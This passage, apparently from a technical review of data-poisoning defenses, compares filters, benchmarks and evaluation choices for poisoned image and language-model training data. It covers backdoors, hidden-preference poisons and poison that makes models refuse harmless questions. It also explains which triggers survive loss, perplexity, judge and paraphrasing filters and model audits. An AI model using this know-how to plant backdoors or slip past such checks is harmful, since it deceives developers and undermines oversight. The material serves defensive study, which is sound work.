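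Filtering helps when the poisoned photos reduce accuracy. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 91.16% accuracy for a network trained on only the clean half of a dataset and 69.68% when the poisoned examples are added. A perfect filter would raise accuracy by more than 21 points. The paper doesn't explain why this differs from earlier results. A developer can find out which case applies only by first separating the clean photos from the poisoned ones.

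### Finding the poison in a mixture

Separating poisoned photos from clean ones seems feasible, because a network trained on a mixture fits the poisoned ones sooner. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use this difference in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*. Their filter trains a network to classify poisoned photos correctly and clean ones wrongly, adds extra classes to widen the difference, and repeats the process. They report lower error than earlier detectors at several poisoning rates.

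*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) reaches a similar result with a network that compresses and rebuilds images. The method learns an approximation of the attacker's noise and adds it to the whole dataset. A classifier trained on the resulting dataset is accurate on the poisoned photos and much worse on the clean ones, and the method uses this difference to detect almost 100% of the poisoned photos. Given the arithmetic above, such a detector may be more useful for choosing which photos to repair than which to delete.

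*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) tests whole datasets, rather than single photos, for poisoning and reports detecting it once 60% of the data is poisoned. When a dataset is fully poisoned, only a whole-dataset result is useful, because the developer has to repair the set or find another one.

### An attack that works on part of the data

Yu and Sakuma (2024), in *Beyond Full Poisoning*, dispute that availability attacks must poison nearly all the training data. They argue that older attacks are weak on partly poisoned data because training lowers the network's loss on the clean photos, while the attacker tries to raise its loss on clean test photos from the same source.

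Their Parameter Matching Attack gives the attacker a different goal. The owner trains a "destination model" on the photos with random wrong labels, plus some clean photos. The owner also trains a second network on the same photos with correct labels and added noise, plus the clean photos, and adjusts the noise to minimise

‖w′ − w‖² / ‖w′ − w₀‖²

Here w₀ and w′ are the destination model's weights before and after a training step, and w is the second network's weights after that step. The idea resembles the decoy model in the KKT attack on linear classifiers. The owner can use clean photos similar to the developer's instead of the developer's own.

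The table lists test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by pixel limit and poisoned share. Clean training gives about 94%.

| Pixel limit (out of 255) | 20% poisoned | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

With the usual noise limit of 8, accuracy stays above 90% at every poisoned share, so the attack's claimed effect appears only with noise three times as strong. Qin and colleagues already considered a limit of 16 hard to hide. At a limit of 25, seven older attacks still left accuracy at 86% or more with 80% of the data poisoned, so the new method does make a difference. The claimed drop of more than 30 points also depends on the dataset and the poisoned share. It is 22 points on CIFAR-10 at 40% poisoned and never exceeds 25 on ImageNet.

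Yu and Sakuma tested their attack against CutMix, adversarial training and a few other defenses. On partly poisoned data, none restored more than 8 points of accuracy. On fully poisoned data, adversarial training raised accuracy from 19.4% to 44.9%, still less than half the accuracy of clean training. They didn't test JPEG or UEraser-Max, the strongest simple options in APBench.

One filter did work when the developer had collected the photos from several sources. It trains a separate network on each source and flags the source whose network has very low test accuracy. This caught the poisoned source every time. It requires a training run for each source, some clean test data, and poison that isn't spread across all the sources. Filtering should also improve accuracy here, since training on the noisy photos along with the clean ones gives much lower accuracy than the clean ones alone probably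 would. Yu and Sakuma accept this but point out that a developer who discards the noisy photos still hasn't used them, so their owner gets the intended result.

### Different tests with the same name

The owner's goal makes the word "defense" confusing. Qin and colleagues call the developer the defender and the owner the attacker. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) reverses these terms, describing altering photos as a defense and learning from them as an attack. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) also presents such alterations as protection.

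Koh and colleagues tested filters for linear classifiers trained on data with only 3% poison, so the filters had to find a few harmful examples among many clean ones. Yu and Sakuma reserve the term "indiscriminate poisoning" for that kind of attack, in which the attacker may add new examples or change existing ones without limit. That freedom lets a few examples do great damage, but it can also make them look odd. In APBench, by contrast, the changes are small and affect all the training data, so the defender has to learn from damaged photos.

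An accuracy of 85% would therefore indicate a serious failure in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 3% poison, but after full poisoning it means that the defense recovered most of the lost accuracy. *SoK* (2025) covers a third setting, federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. Its benchmark includes more than 32 attacks and defenses, and some of the attacks tamper with the devices' model updates, which no filter on training examples could catch.

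### The same photos, trained another way

A developer can sometimes avoid the effects of poisoning by changing the task or the training method. Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR, which learns features without labels, on fully poisoned CIFAR-10. Ten of the 16 existing attacks they tried left it with at least 86% accuracy, compared with 91.3% when trained on clean data. EM, which ruins training with labels, reduced SimCLR's accuracy only to 89.0%. AUE, which Wang and colleagues designed to work with or without labels, reduced it to 52.4%.

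Ye and colleagues tested several tasks at once on Taskonomy, a set of indoor photos labeled for scene type, depth, outlines and other properties. Existing attacks did little damage, and the poisoned photos remained useful for tasks such as dividing an image into regions. Ye and colleagues suggest that the shortcuts suit classification and that shortcuts for different tasks conflict. A photo poisoned for one developer's task can thus be nearly clean for another's, so a filter that ignores the task would discard useful data.

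Because test accuracy depends on the task, their 2025 benchmark scores attacks with another measure. For the weights w of one layer, they calculate

max over small v of |L(w + v) − L(w)|

where L is the training loss. This is the largest change in loss that a slight disturbance v can cause. If it is close to zero, the loss is flat around the current weights, and training steps make little progress. Networks trained on most of the poisoned datasets had lower values than networks trained on clean data. TAP was an exception, since it cuts accuracy sharply without lowering the measure, and Ye and colleagues class it as ordinary poisoning. The measure may help explain why an attack works, but a developer choosing a defense still needs to know the accuracy.

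The attacks are also spreading from images to text, where *TextCloak* (2026) uses them to stop others from fine-tuning language models on the data. When an entire instruction dataset is poisoned, a filter again has no clean examples.

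## Filters on language-model training data

Developers usually take a language model already trained on a huge body of text and fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers. Many of these pairs come from users or public collections, so an attacker can add some too. The simplest filters for this data check how well a model predicts the text.

### Loss filtering

For a language model, the loss on a training pair measures how badly the model predicts the answer:

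loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the instruction, y₁ to yₙ are the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), and p is the probability that the model gives each token.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) proposed removing the training examples with the highest loss. Their poison makes a model treat any text that mentions a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. They added 100 wrongly labelled poisons to a training set of about 5,000 examples and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on it for ten epochs. On 13 tasks that were not in the training data, the model then classified 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive.

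One filter removed the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss after the model had trained for two epochs. It caught half of the poisoned examples but also removed about five clean examples for each poisoned one. A model retrained on the remaining data misclassified 35.2% of the texts, and its validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

The result depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss.

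| Epochs of training before measuring the loss | Share of the data removed to catch half the poison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |
| Random removal, for comparison | 50% |

Before fine-tuning, the model's loss is high on all the data. After two epochs, the model has learned most of the ordinary data but little of the poison. Wan and colleagues found that the attack mostly takes effect between the third and sixth epochs, and by then the loss on the poison is low too. Koh and colleagues saw the same problem in linear classifiers, where the model that scores the data has also trained on the poison.

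Wan and colleagues could find the best time to measure because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a developer wouldn't know this. Stopping training after two epochs is simpler than filtering and doesn't need a second training run. It cut the attack's success rate to 21.4% and lowered validation accuracy by 4.5%.

The filter test covered only wrongly labelled poisons. Correctly labelled ones were weaker but still worked on 55.6% of the texts.

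### When loss filtering does no better than chance

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested the same filter on poison that makes a model refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as discarding half at random would.

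They suggest that the model found the poison easy to learn because its developers had already trained it to refuse harmful requests. The timing of the loss measurement could also explain the result. Wan and colleagues' filter also did no better than chance after six epochs, even though their poison had nothing to do with refusals. The timing explanation fits the 48% better, because if refusals were easier to learn than other answers, most would have had low losses and the filter would have caught far fewer than half of them. Measuring the loss after two epochs as well would have helped to separate the two explanations.

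The filter left 52 poisoned examples among 5,000, so the poisoned share rose slightly, from 1% to 1.04%. Al Mamun and colleagues report the filter's detection rate but not how often a model retrained on the remaining data refuses.

They also dismiss a second filter, which removes the examples that a poisoned model forgets most during further training, because they say the refusals survive that training. But in their own results, many don't. After 150 epochs on clean questions about cricket, the refusal rate on the chosen topics was between 19% and 27%, compared with about 90% for the same type of model before further training. The filter might therefore have found some of the poisoned examples.

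### Perplexity filtering

Perplexity is a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the text. The formula resembles the loss, but a perplexity filter usually scores the instruction instead of the answer, and it uses a separate model that was never trained on the suspect data. Removing the texts with the highest perplexity should catch triggers made of strange words or characters.

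Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind BackdoorBench, tested both filters in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Their poisoned data plants a backdoor while raising a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use the data. They scored perplexity with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and measured loss after two epochs of fine-tuning, the point that worked best in the earlier test.

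The table shows results for an exam benchmark (MMLU), tweets labelled by sentiment (TweetEval) and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse (FalseReject). Each test compared the poisons with an equal number of clean examples.

| | MMLU | TweetEval | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the training data | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Median perplexity, clean texts | 24.65 | 233.11 | 92.39 |
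| Median perplexity, poisoned texts | 20.70 | 59.01 | 34.76 |
| Area under the curve, perplexity filter | 0.414 | 0.098 | 0.084 |
| Poison caught by the perplexity filter | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Area under the curve, loss filter | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a filter rates a randomly chosen poison as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean example. A perfect filter scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the filter usually rated the clean text as more suspicious than the poison. On the tweets, the perplexity filter did this about nine times out of ten.

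The poison caught is the filter's true positive rate when it may remove at most 5% of the clean examples. Removing examples at random at that rate would catch about 5% of the poison, and the filter caught less than that on all three tasks.

The perplexity filter failed because the triggers were not unusual. In two of the three tasks, the trigger was the topic of the text, and texts on one topic can easily be more predictable than a mixed collection. Ordinary tweets have a median perplexity of 233 because they are full of slang, names and fragments.

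The loss filter probably failed because the poisoned answers were easier to learn than the real ones. After fine-tuning, the models still got between 36% and 41% of the exam questions and about 27% of the tweets wrong, but they gave the attacker's answer on at least 95% of triggered inputs in both tasks. A model that has learned the trigger can predict the poisoned answer with confidence, while a hard exam question keeps a high loss. The noise that Huang and colleagues added to photos also made the poisoned examples easier to learn.

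Wu and colleagues note that removing the examples with the lowest loss, instead of the highest, might work. In two of the tasks, the area under the curve was 0.000, so this would have caught almost all the poison. But it would have kept the "James Bond" poisons, which had a high loss at that point in training. A developer who doesn't know the attack can't tell whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples. The results come from a single training run per setting, and the filter tests measure only detection, without retraining.

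### Eleven defenses against one attack

Draganov and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on text, and their poison survived 11 data-level defenses. The poisoned data gives a model a hidden preference for a chosen person, country or religion. It consists of short answers to instructions from Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000.

Nine of the 11 defenses are filters. The other two are a control that removes a random 10% of the data and paraphrasing, in which a language model (GPT-5.1-mini) rewords every answer without removing any data.

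The word-frequency filter looks for words that are unusually common in the suspect data:

ratio(w) = f(w, suspect) / (f(w, reference) + 1/N)

Here f is the share of a dataset's words that are w, and N is the size of the reference dataset. The 1/N term prevents division by zero. The filter removes every example that contains a word with a ratio above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that the filter would flag at most 5% of a separate clean dataset.

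The judge filter also uses GPT-5.1-mini. The model first reads up to 1,000 examples and describes any suspicious themes, then checks every example against that description.

Both filters have an informed version. The informed word-frequency filter compares the training data with a clean copy of the same kind of data, so the poison is the only difference between the two sets. The informed judge gets a full description of the attack, including the target and a list of hints to watch for.

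In this benchmark, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest all work on numerical summaries that a separate text model produces for each instruction and answer. Earlier studies tested the first three on images, and Isolation Forest is a general method for finding outliers. The last filter is a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets, and no real developer would have those examples.

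### Older attacks that the filters stopped

Draganov and colleagues first ran the filters on poisoned data from earlier research. Each cell gives the share of poisoned examples caught, then the share of clean examples removed.

| Poisoned data | Version of the filter | Word frequency | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd inserted word | Basic | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Data that gives a model Hitler's persona | Informed | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
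| Data about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Two attacks that hide a code in ordinary answers | Informed | not run | 100% / 0% |

These results show that the filters work as intended, but only the first row covers the case where the developer doesn't know the attack. An inserted word is also the easiest case for a filter that counts words. In the last row, the judge (GPT-5) had the attack's codebook, so the result shows only that a model can apply a known code. The word-frequency filter missed the data about Israeli dishes even when it had a clean reference set.

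### The newer attack

Against their own poison, the same filters caught almost nothing.

| Share of poison caught | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Judge, basic | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Judge, informed | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

On clean data with similarly short answers, the basic word-frequency filter removed 3.6% of the examples and the basic judge removed 7.8%. The word-frequency filter so removed poisoned and clean examples at almost the same rate, while the basic judge flagged clean examples far more often than poisoned ones. All four filters removed less poison than the control, which removes 10% of all examples.

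The filters flagged examples on little evidence. The word counter flagged computer code because of its formatting. The basic judge flagged an answer that repeated the first four digits of a credit card number. The judge informed of the pro-British poison flagged the answer "Tea. Rain." to a request for two liquids.

The judge's low detection rate is also partly a result of the test's design, because the poisoned data had already passed a similar check by the same model. A different judge model might detect more of it, though the other filters did not have this disadvantage and still failed.

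Draganov and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the filtered data and asked each model about 50 questions such as "Name your favourite religion". The attack success rate is the share of answers that name the target. The table shows this rate for GPT-4.1 Mini on each target and, where available, the average over all four targets and four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B).

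| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK | Four-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% | 53% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% | 53% |
| Judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% | 48% |
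| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% | 36% |
| Activation Clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% | not run |
| Spectral Signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% | not run |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% | not run |
| Isolation Forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% | not run |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% | not run |

Models trained on clean data named the target in 0.25% of answers on average. The paper reports an undefended average of 51% over 32 training runs, but its tables show that this figure covers only the 16 runs on the data used in the defense tests. The average over all 32 runs is 44%.

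Random removal, the control, seemed to strengthen the attack by 5 points on average and weaken it by 10 points for the United Kingdom. Chance can produce differences of that size, so they mean little when comparing two defenses. By this standard, neither version of the word-frequency filter or the judge filter had a clear effect. Activation Clustering did best among the four feature-based filters, averaging 50% on GPT-4.1 Mini against 60% for the control, a small gain at most.

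Draganov and colleagues call the effect of paraphrasing marginal, but it lowered the attack's average success rate from 51% to 36%. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the rate fell from 76% to 24% for Reagan but rose slightly for the United Kingdom.

The classifier stopped the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini completely and roughly halved the pro-Catholic one. It classified 40% of test examples correctly, compared with 20% for guessing among its five classes, and it recognised the Stalin poison best. But it left only 4,266 to 11,965 training examples per target. The control removes just 10% of the data, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from training on less data.

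### Why a filter could hardly win this test

As in APBench, every example in these datasets was poisoned, so any examples a filter kept were poisoned too. A filter could succeed only by removing the most harmful examples or by leaving too few to train on.

The test therefore covers a developer who takes a whole dataset from an attacker. It doesn't show how well the filters would work on a mostly clean dataset with a few poisoned examples. The closest result is for a triggered version of the attack, which used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. The triggered behavior also survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

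A check of ordinary performance might have raised suspicion. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark, after training on the clean short answers, but averaged 29% after training on the poisoned ones. Gemma-3 dropped from 43% to about 17%, while GPT-4.1 and OLMo-2 lost less. To notice the drop, a developer would need to train on a trusted dataset of the same kind for comparison.

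Draganov and colleagues also didn't test whether people would notice a pattern in the data. To the researchers themselves, the examples looked harmless.

Wu and colleagues found a similar limit when they had three language models rewrite exam questions containing a different kind of poison. Triggers made of rare or invisible characters almost never survived, but triggers that were part of a question's topic or format survived in at least 99.58% of cases. Even after a filter removed rewritten questions that were too similar to the original test questions, backdoors worked on at least 90.33% of triggered inputs across all three tasks. Rewriting can remove a trigger that serves no purpose in the text, but it has to preserve the text's meaning, which an attacker can use as the trigger.

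### Number of poisons or share of the data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, even though the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data.

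Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack. Two training sets that were both 40% poisoned, one with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples and the other with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, gave the model the hidden preference about equally strongly.

| | Souly and colleagues | Draganov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | From scratch, with smaller fine-tuning tests | Fine-tuning |
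| Amount of data | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 5,000 or 10,000 examples |
| What the poison plants | Backdoors | A general preference, with no trigger |
| What decides success | Number of poisons | Share of the data |

The difference between pre-training and fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues report the same pattern in fine-tuning. The backdoor's trigger is a more likely cause. Clean data rarely contains it, so extra clean examples do little to correct what the model has learned about it. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, so every clean example helps correct it.

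Other results fit this explanation. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes poison that slants a model's answers about a chosen topic. Adding clean examples on the same topic weakened the attack. Such examples are rare by default, since only 7 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 instructions mention Joe Biden. The paper presents adding them as a possible defense, but one with drawbacks compared with the filter it proposes.

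Al Mamun and colleagues found that a narrower attack needs less poisoned data. When 2% of the data was poisoned, Llama2-7B refused 68% of questions about the chosen topics. When the attack covered a topic in only one context, such as questions about a political party's healthcare policy, poisoning 0.2% of the data produced a refusal rate of 73%. Nobody has directly confirmed the explanation. Draganov and colleagues compared the number and share of poisoned examples only for the version without a trigger, and over a much smaller range of dataset sizes.

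The two findings support different defenses. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned. If the developer adds 10,000 trusted examples, the poisoned share falls from 10% to 5%, but there are still 1,000 poisoned examples. This would weaken an attack that depends on the share and do little against one that depends on the number. Removing a random half of the original data would leave about 500 poisoned examples at about the same 10% share, which would mainly weaken the second kind of attack.

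A good filter reduces both the number and the percentage of poisoned examples. If 1,000 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poisons and wrongly removes 5% of the clean examples leaves 100 poisons among 8,650 examples, or about 1.2%. But if an attack's success depends on the number of poisons, the developer has to know whether 100 is still enough for it to work, however small the percentage.

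False positives also remove more clean data at the scale of pre-training. On 260 billion tokens, a filter with a 5% false positive rate would discard 13 billion, more than twice the training set of the smallest model in the study.

Larger models can be easier to poison. Wan and colleagues poisoned models of different sizes with the same 100 examples, and the attack worked more than twice as often on a model with 3 billion weights as on one with 770 million. A filter tested on a small model could therefore leave enough poison to compromise a larger one. However, the largest model (11 billion weights) was less affected than the smaller ones by another of their attacks, which makes a model produce nonsense whenever it reads a chosen phrase.

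### Poisoning benchmarks for language models

No language-model benchmark is a direct equivalent of BackdoorBench, which tests many filters against many attacks. BackdoorLLM, a 2024 benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, comes closest. According to Draganov and colleagues, its analysis of defenses focuses on auditing the finished model. Their own basic filters caught all the poison in the inserted-word backdoor, which they took from one of BackdoorLLM's datasets.

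Audits can miss the same kinds of attack that filters miss. Al Mamun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard, which checks a fine-tuned model's weights for signs of poisoning. It detected models poisoned with older attacks but classified all ten of their refusal-poisoned models as clean. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models and had GPT-5 judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model, and it did much worse on models with a trigger.

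The PoisonBench suite covers preference data, in which people mark which of two answers they prefer. Wu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such data can also carry backdoors. When they adapted their attack to preference training, it succeeded on at most 30% of triggered inputs, compared with more than 90% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of poisoned data. None of the loss, perplexity or judge filters described here was run on preference data.

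In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out that few measures are standard across tasks. Even "stealthy" can mean that poison is hard to detect or that the attacker uses very little of it. They propose six measures, including persistence, or how well an attack survives defenses and further training. They also replace clean accuracy with a broader measure of clean performance, because accuracy doesn't apply to a model that writes free text.

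In tests of filters on text, Wan et al. report detection, attack success after retraining and the drop in accuracy. Draganov et al. report detection and attack success, but their MMLU-Pro scores are for models trained without a defense. Al Mamun et al. and Wu et al. report only detection for the loss and perplexity filters.

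## How evaluation choices change a filter's reported success

Some tests on text retrained a model after filtering, and others only counted the poisons caught, so their results can't be compared directly. Evaluators also choose how many examples a filter removes, how many trials to run and which accuracy to report. Any of these choices can make the same filter look strong or weak.

### How many examples to remove

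A suspicion score only ranks the examples, so someone still has to decide how many of the highest-ranked ones to remove. Evaluators often use the true number of poisons to choose this cutoff, as the 2021 comparison of older image filters did, but a developer with a real dataset has to guess.

A common rule for Spectral Signatures is to remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisons. A developer who expects 500 poisons in 50,000 images (1%) would therefore remove 750 images. The table assumes a perfect ranking, with every poison ranked above every clean image.

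| Poisons actually present | Poisons caught | Poisons missed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.1%) | 50 | 0 | 700 |
| 500 (1%) | 500 | 0 | 250 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 750 | 1,750 | 0 |

If the guess is too high, the developer loses 700 clean images (1.4% of them), which would hardly change accuracy. If it is too low, 1,750 poisons stay in the training set even though the ranking is perfect, and Pan and colleagues found that about 30 can be enough for a backdoor to work on many inputs.

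One response is to fix a large removal fraction in advance. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) proposes BaDLoss, a filter that tracks each example's loss over 30 epochs and compares it with the losses of 250 examples known to be clean. The filter removes the 40% of examples that differ most from the clean ones. When seven attacks ran together on CIFAR-10, about 8% of the data was poisoned, so the filter would have discarded more than a third of the clean images even if it had ranked every poisoned image first.

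The researchers tuned the defenses on CIFAR-10 and then used the same settings on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The table shows averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on GTSRB, each run separately. Each cell lists attack success, then clean accuracy.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 (used for tuning) | GTSRB (same settings) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20% / 91.89% | 74.41% / 97.63% |
| Activation Clustering | 66.25% / 92.19% | 59.50% / 97.30% |
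| Spectral Signatures | 21.69% / 91.13% | 50.87% / 97.17% |
| Frequency Analysis | 9.90% / 33.24% | 61.15% / 97.10% |
| BaDLoss | 4.02% / 85.05% | 32.70% / 94.65% |

With BaDLoss, the attack success rate was eight times as high on the new dataset as on the one used for tuning, although the rates without a defense were similar. Frequency Analysis, which looks for trigger-like patterns in an image's frequencies, ruined the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 but barely reduced it on the traffic signs. Alex and colleagues attribute BaDLoss's 7-point accuracy loss to the 40% removal fraction, which is too high when only one attack is present.

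The right fraction to remove therefore depends on how many attackers there are, but almost every study tests one attack at a time. When all seven attacks were used together on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed 15% of the data, nearly twice the poisoned share, but three of the attacks still succeeded almost every time. Combining attacks can also change how often they succeed without a defense. A one-pixel trigger on the traffic signs worked 1% of the time by itself and more than 90% of the time alongside the other attacks, perhaps because another attack's patch had made the network sensitive to the same corner of the image.

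Even a developer who knows the poisoned share may remove the wrong examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for models trained on both images and text, and compares it with a cut-off that removes exactly the true poisoned share. In a test with half of the data poisoned, both methods removed half of the data. The new filter removed 92.13% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 4.40% of the time. The cut-off removed 50.80% of the poison, about what random removal would, and the attack succeeded 20.33% of the time. Each result comes from one training run. In another test, where 25% of the data was poisoned, the new filter removed 50% of the data, including a third of the clean examples.

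No removal fraction works well against some attacks. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) tests Spectral Signatures on data for a code-completion model. Removing 2% of the data caught more than half of the poison from every attack except one. Against that one, catching 80% of the poison required removing 60% of the data, and removing the same amount at random would have caught 60%. By contrast, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that removing 10% of a large set of captioned web images cut most attacks to below 1% success with little loss of accuracy. That paper still describes choosing how many samples to remove as a challenging question.

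*SoK* (2025), by Abad, Krček and colleagues, reviews 183 papers on backdoor defenses and is separate from the federated-learning survey with the same short title. Few of the papers explain how to choose a defense's settings in an unknown situation, so the researchers ran 15 defenses with the default settings in their public code. The table shows CIFAR-100 results for three of the defenses that work on the training data. Each cell gives attack success, then clean accuracy, averaged over attacks and networks.

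| Poisoned share | Spectral Signatures | Incompatibility Clustering | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% / 69.1% | 0.6% / 69.2% | 0.4% / 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 41.4% / 53.6% | 55.9% / 69.2% | 8.3% / 12.6% |
| 1% | 63.5% / 57.9% | 65.7% / 68.5% | 22.7% / 12.3% |
| 5% | 79.6% / 55.0% | 80.0% / 66.7% | 47.5% / 12.2% |
| 20% | 95.3% / 46.5% | 95.1% / 63.9% | 68.3% / 9.1% |

Meta-Sift left a nearly useless model on CIFAR-100, even with no poison in the data. On the much larger ImageNet, it was the only defense that worked well, with attack success of at most 1% and accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably understate how well several defenses work. They propose a score for how much a defense's attack success rate varies between datasets. Three defenses scored very well, but two of them reduced accuracy on ImageNet to almost zero and the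 third failed to run there. A defense can therefore score well on this measure while destroying the model's accuracy.

An evaluator can also change the share of poisoned samples when assembling the test pool. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tests filters on spiking neural networks, which process timed pulses instead of ordinary numbers. The attack poisoned 10% of its target class in a set of handwritten digits. The test pool kept all 592 poisoned samples but capped the clean ones at 3,000, which raised the share to 16.5%. The paper uses this higher share to compute both the detection rates and the number of samples that Spectral Signatures removes. It reports this, so readers can correct for it.

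### When a good ranking gives a bad decision

Evaluators can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve, as in some of the tests on text. This measures only how well a filter ranks poisoned examples against clean ones, and a filter that ranks them very well can still miss all the poison if its threshold is badly set.

Suppose 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, and every poison scores higher than 99% of the clean images but lower than the other 1%, about 500 images. A filter that is given the poison count and removes the 75 highest-scoring images, 1.5 times that count, would remove only clean ones. With 500 poisons and 750 removals, the same ranking would catch 255 poisons, or about half. The area under the ROC curve is 0.99 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how rare the poison is.

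A fixed threshold can also fail when the scores shift. If every poison scores 0.4 and every clean example scores below 0.3, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of the poisons.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured this kind of failure in filters that screen the documents a language model retrieves before it answers a question, where an attacker has planted false documents in the collection. These filters don't examine training data, but like the defenses that do, they score items and use a threshold to decide which to keep.

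The released code for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else, the system still retrieved 93% of the passages, so the attack remained a threat. But the area under the curve for their re-implementation of RAGuard, a published filter, fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and the share of poison it missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Much of the filter's earlier success had depended on the question being in the planted passages.

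Another experiment more clearly separated a filter's ability to rank documents from its decisions about which to block. The researchers padded short medical poisons with shuffled words until they were as long as the clean documents. The filter they had trained missed none of the original poisons. On the padded ones, its area under the curve was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% at its usual threshold and 32.1% at a new threshold that blocked 5% of the clean documents. Most of the failure therefore came from the threshold. A developer could have fixed part of it by changing the threshold, but only after noticing that the scores had shifted.

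Kumar and Sahaym also checked 21 published evaluations of such filters. Eight demonstrably used poison containing the question, and five used poison that stood out by its length or by repeated text. In one of those five, the clean passages all had 100 words and the poisons had 119 to 162, so word count alone separated them with an area under the curve of 0.999. Twelve of the 21 reported no false positive rate at the threshold in use. A target rate can't replace a measured one, because one filter designed to block 1% of clean documents blocked 10.3% in Kumar and Sahaym's tests.

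The proposed remedy is to measure such cues before running any filter, by checking how often the question appears in the poisoned documents and how much their lengths differ from those of clean documents. These measurements are a rough guide, since their predictions were in the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual combinations of collection, attack and filter.

Filters on training data can also pick up such cues. An obvious example is the inserted-word backdoor that Draganov and colleagues' basic filters caught completely. A subtler one is poison that was processed differently from the clean data. *Temporal Poisoning* rebuilt its poisoned samples from raw data instead of reusing the stored copies. It separately tests whether the resulting difference in augmentation, and not the trigger, explains the one case in which a filter found the poison.

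### How many trials a comparison needs

An attack success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. If an attack succeeds in a share p of n independent trials, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

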